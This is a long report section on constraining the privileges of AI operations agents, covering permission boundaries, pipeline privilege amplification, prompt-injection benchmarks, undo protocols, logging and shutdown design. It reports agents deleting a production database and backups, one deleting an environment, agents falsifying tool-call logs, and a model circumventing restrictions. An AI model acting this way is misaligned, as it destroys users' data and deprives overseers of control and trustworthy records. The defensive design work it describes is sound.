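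In another example, María wants Zhang to create user accounts for her company. She sets these conditions:

1. Zhang can create a user only if he attaches a boundary that María wrote.
2. That boundary keeps new users away from the company's log storage and one production machine.
3. Zhang cannot edit the boundary policies, including his own.
4. Zhang cannot remove a boundary from anyone.

When Zhang first tries to create a user named Nikhil, he forgets to attach the permissions boundary, and AWS rejects the request. He then attaches it and gives Nikhil full rights to manage accounts and read access to storage. Nikhil can read the storage, but he can't create users because the boundary doesn't allow it.

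An AWS boundary caps the permissions a delegated administrator can grant, but the cap can be higher than the administrator's own permissions. Zhang cannot read the storage himself, yet the boundary allows him to give Nikhil that right, which Kubernetes' rule would have prevented. AWS notes that María is therefore effectively trusting Zhang with the storage as well.

AWS says the main use of boundaries is to limit the roles that developers create. The operations agent could similarly create a cloud role when a new node needs one, and the company would require that role to have a boundary that excludes backups, the log archive and the images of future nodes. The third and fourth conditions matter most for an agent because without them it could remove the limit while fixing an unrelated error.

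The intersection has an important exception. In AWS, a resource such as a stored password can have its own policy that grants access directly to a user. Within one AWS account, the effective permissions are then:

effective = ((*I* ∩ *B*) ∪ *Q*) − *D*

Here *I* is what the user's policies grant, *B* is the boundary, *Q* is what resources grant directly to the user, and *D* is what any policy explicitly denies. A boundary that only omits the password service doesn't block a direct grant, so Nikhil could read a password if that password's policy named him. He can't access the log storage, because his boundary explicitly denies it. Anything the agent must never access therefore needs an explicit denial.

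### Credentials for one task

A permanent credential gives the operations agent all its permissions even when no alarm has gone off. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes a new credential for each task that expires when the task ends. The credential works only with a secret key that the harness holds and the model never sees. It grants only the permissions that are defined in advance for that type of task and that both the agent and whoever started the task already have. If the agent needs more, it has to start a new task with new authorization.

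Short credential lifetimes help most when credentials are stolen or forgotten. They do much less to stop an agent from making a harmful change during its task, since ten minutes is enough time to delete a database. An agent can also leave behind lasting changes, such as a new account or a running pod. AWS addresses part of this problem. According to AWS's *Understanding permissions*, policies on a temporary session can restrict but not expand the underlying user's permissions, and a permissions boundary can cap the permissions of any roles created during the session.

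Silverlock also proposes using logs to revise permissions, with a person reviewing each change. He warns that an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and that a permission nobody has used for months may be needed for a rare recovery. Operations agents have many of these rarely used permissions, so removing everything an agent had not used in the past quarter might leave it unable to restore a backup.

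### Proposing a change and applying it

The company can also split one powerful credential into two. The agent gets one that can read the cluster and propose changes, and a separate service holds the one that applies them:

1. The agent writes the new memory limit for the shop to a branch of the repository that holds the cluster's settings.
2. A program that the agent cannot change compares the new settings with the current ones and checks the differences against fixed rules. For example, it rejects any change to the agent's own namespace or to the account a pod runs under.
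3. If the rules require it, a person reviews the differences.
4. The service applies exactly the version that passed, and the agent reads the result.

The last step must use the version that the program and the person checked. Otherwise the agent could change the branch after approval. Silverlock similarly requires that the complete request for each tool call be frozen before the check, and that the harness then execute that same request.

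This prevents the agent from making most changes directly, but it slows the response to an outage. The company might let the agent restart pods directly and use the slower route for everything else.

The service that applies changes is often a build pipeline, which can undo the separation. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms. An agent may run in a tight sandbox, but a workflow it triggers can run with production credentials and permission to deploy. If the agent can write the script that the workflow executes, it can use those credentials without holding them. It may also find tokens in the workflow's logs, and neither method requires a software flaw.

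Goel tested this along with three other risks, using an agent built on GPT‑5.1. Each risk had ten runs without a defense and ten with one:

| Risk | Defense | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a shell when file access would do | List of allowed tools | 40% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in files | Content filter | 90% | 50% |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Removing the secrets | 100% | 0% |
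| Running a pipeline script that leaks secrets | Policy check on the script | 100% | 0% |

The scenarios were artificial and there were few runs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real companies. But the pattern is plausible. Removing a privilege or checking a concrete action worked in every run, while filtering text failed half the time. The policy check also sped up the pipeline runs because the agent made fewer exploratory tool calls.

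To prevent privilege amplification, the company should count a pipeline's permissions as the agent's own whenever the agent can influence what the pipeline runs. Tests of unmerged code should run without production credentials. The agent should be able to edit the cluster's settings but not the pipeline's definition, and the service that applies the settings should treat them as data and never run scripts from the same branch.

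### Splitting one operations agent into several

A single agent that investigates an outage needs access to measurements, logs and internal documents. In July 2026, Red Hat demonstrated a way to divide this access among several agents. One agent queries measurements, another searches logs and a third reads documents about past incidents. Each runs in its own OpenShell sandbox with its own network rules, and a program deletes the sandbox when the agent finishes. A coordinating model receives only summaries. The demonstration used real sandboxes and network rules with simulated data.

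If someone plants an instruction in the logs, the log agent may follow it but cannot reach the other two systems. Red Hat stresses that separate agents in one container would not have this protection, since they would share memory, credentials and network access.

The coordinator can still pass on the attack if the log agent returns a false diagnosis, because a summary from a fellow agent can look more reliable than the log entry it came from. For this reason, Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results. In Red Hat's design, the coordinator also starts the agents through a shell command in the pod that sets their network rules. Unless something restricts that shell, the coordinator could loosen those rules, and its reachable privilege would include everything the three agents can do.

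Red Hat's agents only investigate. Splitting an agent's work among several agents is harder when they make changes, because some parts of the infrastructure control others. Suppose a company replaces its operations agent with one agent for pods, one for network rules and one for nodes. The first two have much less power than the original agent. But the node agent can still reach every pod on any node it changes, along with those pods' credentials, so it needs the strictest limits of the three, such as a short list of approved images and no access to text from outsiders.

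### The confused deputy

Even a program with carefully chosen privileges can use them on behalf of the wrong party. Norm Hardy described this in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a shared computer could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output. One user entered the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did and could not specify whose authority it was using.

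As a remedy, Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability, which names the file and carries permission to write to it. A user without that permission could not have supplied the capability, so the compiler would not have used its own rights by accident.

Goel describes an agent with the same weakness, though he doesn't call it a confused deputy. An assistant has access to all of a company's source code. An employee without access to a project asks it for a file from that project, and the assistant fetches the file with its own credentials. Goel recommends giving the agent a token limited to the requester's permissions.

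An agent can act for someone by impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it uses the person's own token, so it gets all of that person's permissions, and the log doesn't show which of them acted. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and receives limited rights. In a Red Hat demonstration, an agent's effective permissions are the intersection of the user's and its own. Bob can read finance and administration documents, and his agent can read finance and engineering documents, so when the agent acts for Bob it can read only finance and public documents.

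If that agent calls another, the token records each step, and the system allows only the actions that everyone in the chain has permission to take. Agents therefore cannot gain rights by calling each other, and an investigator can see who asked whom.

This prevents the assistant in Goel's example from fetching the file, but it is less useful for the operations agent. First, Red Hat's system refuses every request without a user behind it, and an alarm at 3 a.m. has no user. The company could instead have an engineer authorize certain tasks in advance, as Silverlock suggests, so that the agent acts under the engineer's standing authority. But such an engineer usually has very broad rights, so intersecting them with the agent's removes little. Second, a stranger whose text in a log persuades the agent to act does not appear in the chain.

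### Permissions that can only shrink

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit an agent's privileges through rules on individual tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the run, alert the user or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. A policy for the operations agent might contain these rules, in simplified form:

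```
allow  scale      when  namespace == "shop" and copies <= 10
allow  start_pod  when  namespace == "shop"
forbid start_pod  when  not account == "shop-web"
```

Different tasks need different policies, and writing each one by hand would take too long. A language model therefore writes a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The danger is that planted text could mislead this model into adding permissions. Shi and colleagues prevent it from doing so unnoticed. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

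*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

When a policy changes, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't. Lowering the limit from 10 copies to 6 allows no new calls, so the change takes effect at once. Raising it from 10 to 20 would allow a call for 15 copies, so someone has to approve it. A change that removes one permission and adds another also needs approval.

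Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT‑4o:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with human review | 0% |

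The agents performed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

The 1.0% measures how well the model wrote policies rather than how much the approval rule helped, because that setting approved every expansion. The human review was also a favorable case, since Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never accept an attacker's address. GPT‑4o is also an old model. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 let 6.8% of attacks through without Progent and 0.5% with it.

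*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because people make mistakes writing policies by hand and because its automatic updates depend on prompts. It recommends using a separate model to evaluate updates. The solver already addresses part of this objection, since a misled model can propose expanding a policy but cannot put the expansion into effect. The solver does not protect against a first policy that is too broad, and every later policy can then stay too broad without anyone being asked to approve it.

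Progent also compares sets of tool calls, not their consequences. If the sample policy lacked its third rule, a single permitted call could start a pod under a powerful account, and the solver would not detect the problem because the set of permitted calls had not grown. Whoever writes the policy must first work out what privileges the agent could gain through the calls it permits. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent that may remove nodes to remove the wrong one.

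### Which approvals are worth asking for

Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. That is manageable for office tasks, but an operations agent might need approval more often because a diagnosis often leads to parts of the system that nobody expected. The best-known evidence against asking for approval of every action is Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

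The figure alone doesn't show that the users were careless, since most requests may have been harmless. But someone who rejected 7% of prompts at random would produce the same figure and miss 93% of the harmful ones. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how many of the harmful requests the users rejected. The decline in attention that Anthropic saw as prompts accumulated is stronger evidence of carelessness.

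Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. This may be a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, whose mistakes often stay in a local folder until someone merges them. It works less well for an operations agent, which can delete a node before anyone interrupts it.

An approval is a useful limit when the request is rare, a mistake would be costly, and the person can check the facts without relying on the agent. Fixed rules should decide the rest:

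| Request from the operations agent | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Restart a crashed copy of the shop | A fixed rule |
| Run up to ten copies of the shop | A fixed rule |
| Let the shop contact a new outside address | A person |
| Start a pod under an account the agent has not used before | A person |
| Delete data that has no tested backup | A person |
| Change the agent's own limits, logs or restart settings | A person, who also makes the change |

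An agent has already deleted a company's production database, so requests to delete data need particular care. Anthropic has built a mode in which a model approves actions in place of the user, but it helps only as far as that model is reliable.

The person approving a change needs to see exactly what would change and which accounts and systems it would make reachable. For example, she can check a prompt that reads "Allow all pods in the shop namespace to contact this address, which no pod has contacted before?" but not one that reads "Allow the agent to fix the payment problem?" A program that the agent cannot alter should produce the description of the change, because a summary by the agent would repeat any false diagnosis it had accepted.

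The approval service also has to run where the agent can't control it, or the agent could approve its own requests by starting a pod under the service's account. If nobody answers a request at night, it should expire without taking effect. The company therefore has to decide in advance which emergency repairs the agent may make alone, and accept that some outages will last until an engineer responds.

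## Undoing, recording and stopping an agent's operations

Some repairs the operations agent makes alone at night will be wrong. An engineer then has to find out what the agent did, restore the system and perhaps stop the agent before it does more. Each of these jobs is much harder if it relies on parts of the cluster that the agent manages.

### Which operations can be undone

An action is reversible if someone can return the system to its earlier state within a known time, using only data and access that the action left intact. A deletion that also removes the backups is therefore irreversible, even if the company made backups every night.

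Undoing a change doesn't undo its consequences. If the agent deletes a network rule, an engineer can restore it in seconds but can't take back the data that left the cluster in the meantime. Raising the shop from zero copies to three puts it back online, but doesn't bring back the customers who bought elsewhere.

These are ten routine operations on the company's cluster:

| Operation | Can the change be undone? | What can remain afterwards |
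|---|---|---|
| Restart a pod of the shop | No, but a new copy replaces it | Failed requests; loss of anything held only in memory |
| Change the number of copies | Yes | Lost orders or extra cost |
| Change a memory limit | Yes | Work lost when the kernel killed a program |
| Open the network to a new address | Yes | Data that has left the cluster |
| Move all pods off a node | Yes | Short interruptions |
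| Update a node's kernel | Yes, if the old version is still on the node | Interruptions from two restarts |
| Replace a database password | Yes, if someone kept the old one | Failed requests from programs that were locked out |
| Filter what the log collector keeps | Yes | A gap in the log |
| Remove a node | Only with a copy of its disk | Loss of data written since that copy |
| Delete a storage volume | Only with a delay or a separate backup | Loss of data written since that backup |

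An approval rule that considered only whether a change can be undone would be too cautious about restarting a pod, which is strictly irreversible but one of the safest operations here, and too lenient about opening the network, which is easy to reverse but may do the most harm. Many consequences also grow with time, so a reversible mistake stays small only if somebody notices it soon.

A small edit can trigger a destructive operation. Yang and colleagues distinguish updates that a cloud service makes on a running machine, such as attaching a disk, from updates that destroy the machine and create a new one. Switching a standard machine to a spot machine, a cheaper kind that the provider can take back, changes only one setting in an infrastructure-as-code file but requires destroying the machine. A program that checks the agent's proposals therefore needs to examine both the edit and the operations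 that will follow from it.

### STRATUS and repairs that must not make things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that find and repair faults in cloud systems without waiting for a person. The agents can take only actions that can be undone. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read, a mitigation agent makes changes, and an undo agent reverses them. Fixed program logic, not a language model, determines which agent runs next.

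The rule is called Transactional No-Regression. It requires that an attempted repair never leave the system in a worse state than before, where "worse" means a higher severity score:

*μ*(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts in state *s*, |*V*| the number of broken promises about service quality, and |*L*| the number of unhealthy nodes. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each attempted repair is a transaction:

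1. The mitigation agent records the current state.
2. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It calculates the severity again. If the severity has not risen, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

Suppose the severity is *b* when STRATUS detects the fault. Reads don't change the severity, a transaction that isn't undone can't raise it, and undoing a transaction restores the severity from before it. By induction, the severity between transactions never exceeds *b*.

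The proof holds only if undo restores the earlier state exactly and only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS therefore refuses any action that has no matching undo operation, or replaces the action with one that does. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It keeps the agent's changes on a stack and reverses the newest first. Changes to settings are fairly simple to undo in Kubernetes, because the undo agent can write back the old settings and let the cluster's controllers restore the rest.

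The severity cannot rise between transactions, but it can rise during one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The formal record shows 15 before and after, although customers used the system while the severity was 30. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is not practical for every application or for interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

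The severity score includes only what somebody monitors. Deleting an old payroll archive may trigger no alert, so STRATUS would keep the transaction. An agent that can change the monitoring system could also satisfy the rule by accident, because switching off an alert lowers the score without repairing anything. A separate service should therefore calculate the score. The lock on changes covers only STRATUS's own agents, but engineers and other programs also change a cluster, so an undo might overwrite an engineer's repair.

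The ability to undo made a large difference in tests. With GPT‑4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud faults, while the best of the other agents solved 6. When Chen and colleagues limited STRATUS to one attempt per problem, it solved 2. With repeated attempts but no undo, it solved 3, because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The extra attempts raised its average time to about 14 minutes per problem, compared with less than 4 for the runner-up.

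STRATUS also solved 9 of 18 problems in ITBench, a similar set of tests, but this result is weaker than it looks. Eight of the 18 could be solved by restarting the failing pods, because the program that simulated the fault did not recognize the new pods. In a real cluster, a wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after the restart.

### How well current agents repair clusters

Several of the same researchers built a harder test. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, gave agents 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems and ran each problem three times. They hid the fault simulator from the agents and checked the state of the system instead of its alerts. In half of the runs they added noise, which means short disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. The percentages below are for runs without and with noise:

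| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT‑5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, and some then dismissed evidence of the actual fault.

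When agents misdiagnosed a fault, they still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent corrected itself when the fault persisted, and sometimes a standard remedy happened to work. A company can accept repairs made without a correct diagnosis when the remedy is reversible, but they are a poor basis for letting an agent remove a node.

Thirteen problems involved kinds of failure that AIOpsLab and ITBench lack, such as faulty hardware and self-sustaining overloads. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, compared with 60.8% of the problems taken from the older tests. With noise, its success rate on the thirteen was 48.7%. Noise shouldn't help, so chance probably has a large effect on results from so few problems. In one of the thirteen, a disk returned occasional read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code blamed the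 application in every run and never suggested checking the disk.

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT‑5.4 are no longer their developers' strongest models, so current agents would probably do better. But the success rate doesn't measure what state the agent leaves behind when it fails, which the company also needs to know.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, also reports results from real operations. An agent called XiHe assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and shortened the search for causes by 25.8%. Another agent, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of errors that it introduced itself, after more than a year in use. The review cautions that all such figures come from the operators that built the agents and that nobody has replicated them independently.

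### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS supplies software to car rental companies and kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the volume that held the database while working on a routine task in PocketOS's test environment.

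Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token that covered the whole account on the user's machine and sent a single deletion request to Railway's API. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it had concluded that deleting the volume was a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

If a person had deleted the volume through Railway's website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. The API deleted volumes at once. The deletion also cascaded to the volume's backups, so they no longer appeared in the interface. Railway recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder said in an April 27 update quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab does not say whether the recovery used them.

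Railway needed a delay on deletion that applied to every route, though a narrower token would also have reduced the damage. It had built the delay into the route that people used but not the one that programs used, a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation.

The gap between Railway's API and its website had already harmed at least one customer, whose report doesn't mention an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replies that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation says, and that the 48-hour window covers only the website. By May 1, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) had announced the same window for the API. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

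Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the provider. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the deletion cannot be undone. An agent that works with several providers may therefore use two nearly identical commands, only one of which is reversible, so the company has to check each provider's rules before it classifies the operation.

Delaying deletion can block legitimate work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, another Railway customer complains that a volume awaiting deletion prevents new deployments, and learns that customers cannot force the deletion. A button for immediate deletion would solve this customer's problem, but it would remove the protection if an agent could use it with its token. A delay also helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. PocketOS's whole business stopped working, which is hard to miss for 48 hours, but a deleted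 archive might go unnoticed until the next audit.

### The AWS interruption

In December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour interruption that press reports linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment," according to The Decoder's summary.

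Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said that any developer tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times had reported a second incident, involving another AI tool. Amazon said it was entirely false that this second incident had affected AWS.

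The two accounts of the December event are compatible, because an overly broad role made the deletion possible and Kiro chose to delete. According to Gizmodo, two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but the engineer working with it had broader permissions than usual. The missing limit was a required approval that applied even when the person using the agent had enough rights to act alone. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which fits this reading.

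Many cloud updates work by deleting and recreating an environment. With good configuration files, this restores every setting, but the service can be down for hours in the meantime. An agent that compares only the settings before and after would miss the outage and count the operation as harmless.

### Records made out of the agent's reach

After either incident, someone had to reconstruct what the agent had done. At the panel that Superuser reported on, Janet Kuo called logging outside the sandbox "out-of-band logging". The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox does this by tracing when a sandbox starts, what operations it goes through and when it stops, without looking into the agent's memory. Hema Bontha added that a sandbox and an outside log together let people establish who was accountable after an incident.

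On the company's cluster, the API server can log every request that would change the cluster, a supervisor outside the sandbox can log connections, and the service that runs the model can log prompts and outputs. All of these records should go to a store that lets the cluster add entries but not change or delete them. If the senders number their entries, a missing number shows that an entry is missing.

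The harness's log is still useful because it contains the agent's stated reasons, which an outside observer can't see. But an agent that controls its harness can falsify that log, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their tool calls in July. An investigator should therefore compare it with the API server's log. If the API server deleted a volume and the harness's log contains no such request, either another program used the agent's account or the harness's log is wrong.

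A sufficiently privileged agent can also reach a recorder that runs on the same machine. NVIDIA puts the recorder on separate hardware, its BlueField cards. These are data processing units, which combine a network connection with their own processor. NVIDIA describes monitoring and policy enforcement on the cards as isolated from the host system, so an agent that controls the host's kernel should not be able to control the recorder.

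In October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Sentry, a design for securing agents while they run. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* describes the problem as an agent that completes its task but crosses a security boundary. NVIDIA lists Sentry among its posts on BlueField, which suggests that Sentry uses this separation. The hardware companion to OpenShell works on the same principle.

The cards need updates too, so someone other than the operations agent has to maintain them, or at least decide which software they accept.

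To undo an action, the system also needs a record of the old state, stored before the action changes it. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for agent systems, uses a technique from databases and logs every action with an identifier, time, source, destination and completion status. If a harness crashes halfway through a kernel update, the unfinished entry shows where to resume. *SAFEFLOW* also tracks dependencies between steps. If the agent adds a node, moves the shop there and then learns that the node is faulty, the system can roll back those two steps without undoing an unrelated change to the payroll program.

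The company has to decide what the agent may do when the log store is unavailable. If Airlock's rule that a connection must wait for its log entry applied to every action of the operations agent, the agent couldn't repair the shop while the log store was down. A reasonable compromise would be to let the agent restart pods while the API server keeps the records locally, but block any action that could destroy data until the store is back.

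### Who holds the last credential

Stopping the operations agent takes more than ending its harness. A controller would start a new one, and a pod that the agent created earlier would keep running under its own account. An engineer needs to do roughly the following, from outside the cluster:

1. Remove the permissions of the agent's accounts at the API server.
2. Cut off the harness's access to the service that runs the model.
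3. Shut down the harness and prevent its controller from replacing it.
4. Search the records for accounts, pods and scheduled jobs that the agent created, and remove those that should not exist.

The engineer removes the agent's permissions first because this stops further changes even if the other steps take an hour. It works only if the API server can still be trusted. If the agent might have gained full rights over the cluster, the engineer has to act one layer lower, through the cloud account that owns the machines or, if the machines are in the company's own building, by disconnecting them.

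The last credential can revoke every other credential, and none of them can revoke it. In a cloud, it usually belongs to the account owner. People should hold it, and the agent should have no permission to read, replace or disable it, even as part of routine cleanup. An emergency account that nobody has used for a year looks like an abandoned one, so an agent assigned to remove abandoned accounts might delete it in good faith.

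One engineer on duty should be able to stop an agent alone, because a false alarm means some hours of manual work. Restoring the agent's access, or using the emergency credential for anything besides stopping the agent, can do much more damage and should require two people. Every use of the emergency credential should alert others, since a stolen one is more dangerous than the agent.

### Recovery must not depend on what the agent manages

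Emergency access is useless if it fails together with the cluster. For example, if engineers keep the emergency password in a password store that runs as pods on the cluster, a mistake by the operations agent in a network rule can make the store unreachable. The engineers then can't get the password they need to repair the rule.

The test for overlap also finds this kind of problem. Let *D* be everything that a means of recovery needs in order to work, and *R*, as before, everything the agent can change. The company can rely on that means against the agent only if

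*D* ∩ *R* = ∅

For the emergency login, *D* may include the login service, the network names it uses, the engineers' remote access and the phone app that confirms their identity. A company that traces these dependencies will probably find some that run on the cluster. It can move those dependencies elsewhere or keep a second, simpler way to log in.

Backups need the same treatment. PocketOS's backups were tied to the volume they were supposed to protect, so one request affected both. The company in the example should store its backups under a separate account. The agent may start a backup and check whether it succeeded, but it should not have permission to delete backups, shorten how long the company keeps them, or change their encryption key. The company can't restore a backup without its key.

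Restoring an etcd backup taken before engineers removed an agent's permissions can give the agent those permissions again, because the backup contains the cluster's roles and accounts as well as its settings. It may also contain pods and scheduled jobs from before anyone noticed a fault. The engineers should therefore restore the backup with the agent's harness disconnected, and remove the permissions again before reconnecting anything.

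### When the agent keeps the service alive

Stopping the agent does not stop the web shop, because the kubelets keep the containers running and the controllers replace pods that crash. But the work that only the agent does stops. A rise in traffic may overload the shop within minutes because nobody adds copies. A disk fills up or a certificate expires within days. If the agent was replacing nodes when it stopped, half of them may be empty, and the rest may have too little spare capacity to absorb another failure.

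An engineer who expects the shop to fail if she stops the agent will hesitate, and the agent can do more damage in the meantime. The company can make the decision easier beforehand by having simple programs with fixed rules renew certificates and add copies of a service when traffic rises. It can also give temporary changes an expiry time, so that they end even if the agent that made them is no longer running.

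Engineers need a way to reverse an agent's unfinished operations without involving the agent. STRATUS's undo agent, despite its name, only works through the stack of changes mechanically. If the stack is stored outside the harness, an ordinary program with its own credential could therefore reverse the changes after the engineers have cut off the agent. An engineer should be able to choose whether to reverse them, because returning ten nodes to an old kernel with a known flaw may be worse than leaving the cluster with two kernel versions.

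The people who take over also have to know how to do the work. If the agent has handled every alarm for a year, the engineers may never have replaced a node on this cluster. Switching the agent off for a planned day every month or so would keep them in practice and show what depends on the agent while it is still available to help.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model that can work on a problem alone for a very long time. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's evaluations had not predicted. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together got around a restriction. In response, OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of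 a session and can pause it until a user has looked at it.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. These are the company's own judgments, and OpenAI notes that the model might not attempt the same action again in a replay.

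OpenAI could withdraw the model from its users until the safeguards were ready. The company in the example can do the same only if the shop can run without its operations agent. Pausing a session is safe when the agent is working on a mathematical proof, but may not be when it has just emptied half the nodes. A monitor for the operations agent should therefore let a separate program, with its own credential, complete or reverse the current step. The agent could then return with read access only, and regain its other permissions one at a time as engineers compare its proposals with what they would have done.

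## Letting agents allocate computing resources

Whoever divides up processors, memory, model calls and money decides which jobs run, so the task is more dangerous than it seems. Suppose the operations agent isn't allowed to delete the log store but can lower its memory limit. If it sets the limit below what the store needs, the kernel will kill the store. The agent could also raise the priority of the web shop's pods above that of the store's, since Kubernetes removes pods with lower priority when the nodes are full. Either change would look like routine tuning in the API server's log.

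An agent that allocates computing resources may also need a share of them, as when the operations agent raises the memory limit of its own harness. It can favor itself without any selfish motive, because a shortage in its own namespace interrupts its work at once, while a shortage in the payroll program may go unnoticed until the end of the month.

### The conservation rule

The basic safeguard is a conservation rule that whatever an agent gives to a child comes out of its own allowance. A child is any agent or job that another agent starts. An agent with 100 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor for an hour) might give two children 40 each and keep 20. If one of those children then gives 15 to its own child, it has 25 left.

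Let *b*ᵢ be what agent *i* still has and *S* what all the agents have spent so far. A gift moves hours from one *b* to another, and spending moves them from a *b* to *S*. Neither changes the total:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ + *S* = 100

As long as no balance can fall below zero, the whole family can never spend more than 100 hours, however many agents it contains.

Without the rule, each child might inherit its parent's cap of 100. If every agent starts three children, for four generations, the number of agents is

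1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

Suppose an agent may use 100 hours of computing time and create three child agents with the same cap, and each child may do the same. After four generations of children, there are 121 agents that may use 12,100 hours in total. One more generation would raise the total to 36,400. Attenuation, the rule that a child's permissions can't be wider than its parent's, doesn't prevent this growth because no agent has a higher cap than its parent. Giving a second agent permission to read a file doesn't create another file, but giving it a copy of a 100-hour budget makes another 100 hours available.

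The balances have to be in a ledger that the agents cannot edit. The ledger must also subtract hours from one balance and add them to another in a single step. Otherwise an agent with 100 hours could send two transfers of 80 at the same moment, and both could go through.

### How existing systems enforce the rule

Operating-system designers have used versions of this rule for decades, though each system counts only some resources:

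| System | What it limits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EROS space banks | Storage | Processor time, network use, outside spending |
| seL4 untyped memory | Physical memory, including the kernel's own records | Processor time (a separate mechanism), outside spending |
| Linux control groups | Memory, processor time, disk traffic, number of processes | GPU time, totals over a month, outside spending |
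| Kubernetes quotas | Processors, memory and GPUs requested in a namespace; number of pods and other objects | Totals over a month, outside spending |

In EROS, a research operating system of the 1990s, every page of storage came from a space bank. A program could create a smaller bank inside its own and hand it to a program it did not trust. A page taken from the inner bank also counted against the outer one. A bank's owner could destroy it to reclaim everything allocated from it and from the banks below it. The same design would let an agent recover its storage from all its descendant agents without their cooperation.

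seL4, a small kernel with a mathematical proof of its correctness, gives all free memory to the first program at startup, in the form of capabilities to "untyped" memory. The holder can turn a piece into usable objects, such as a page or a thread, or split it into smaller pieces for its children. The kernel will not fund two children from the same piece. Its own records about a new thread also come out of the requester's memory, so a program that starts thousands of threads uses up its own allowance and not a common pool. Genode, a framework for building operating systems, has parents fund their children in a similar way.

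A newer version of the seL4 kernel can limit a thread to, say, 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, but it doesn't check that the time allotted to all threads fits within the processor's capacity. The program that allots the time has to check this.

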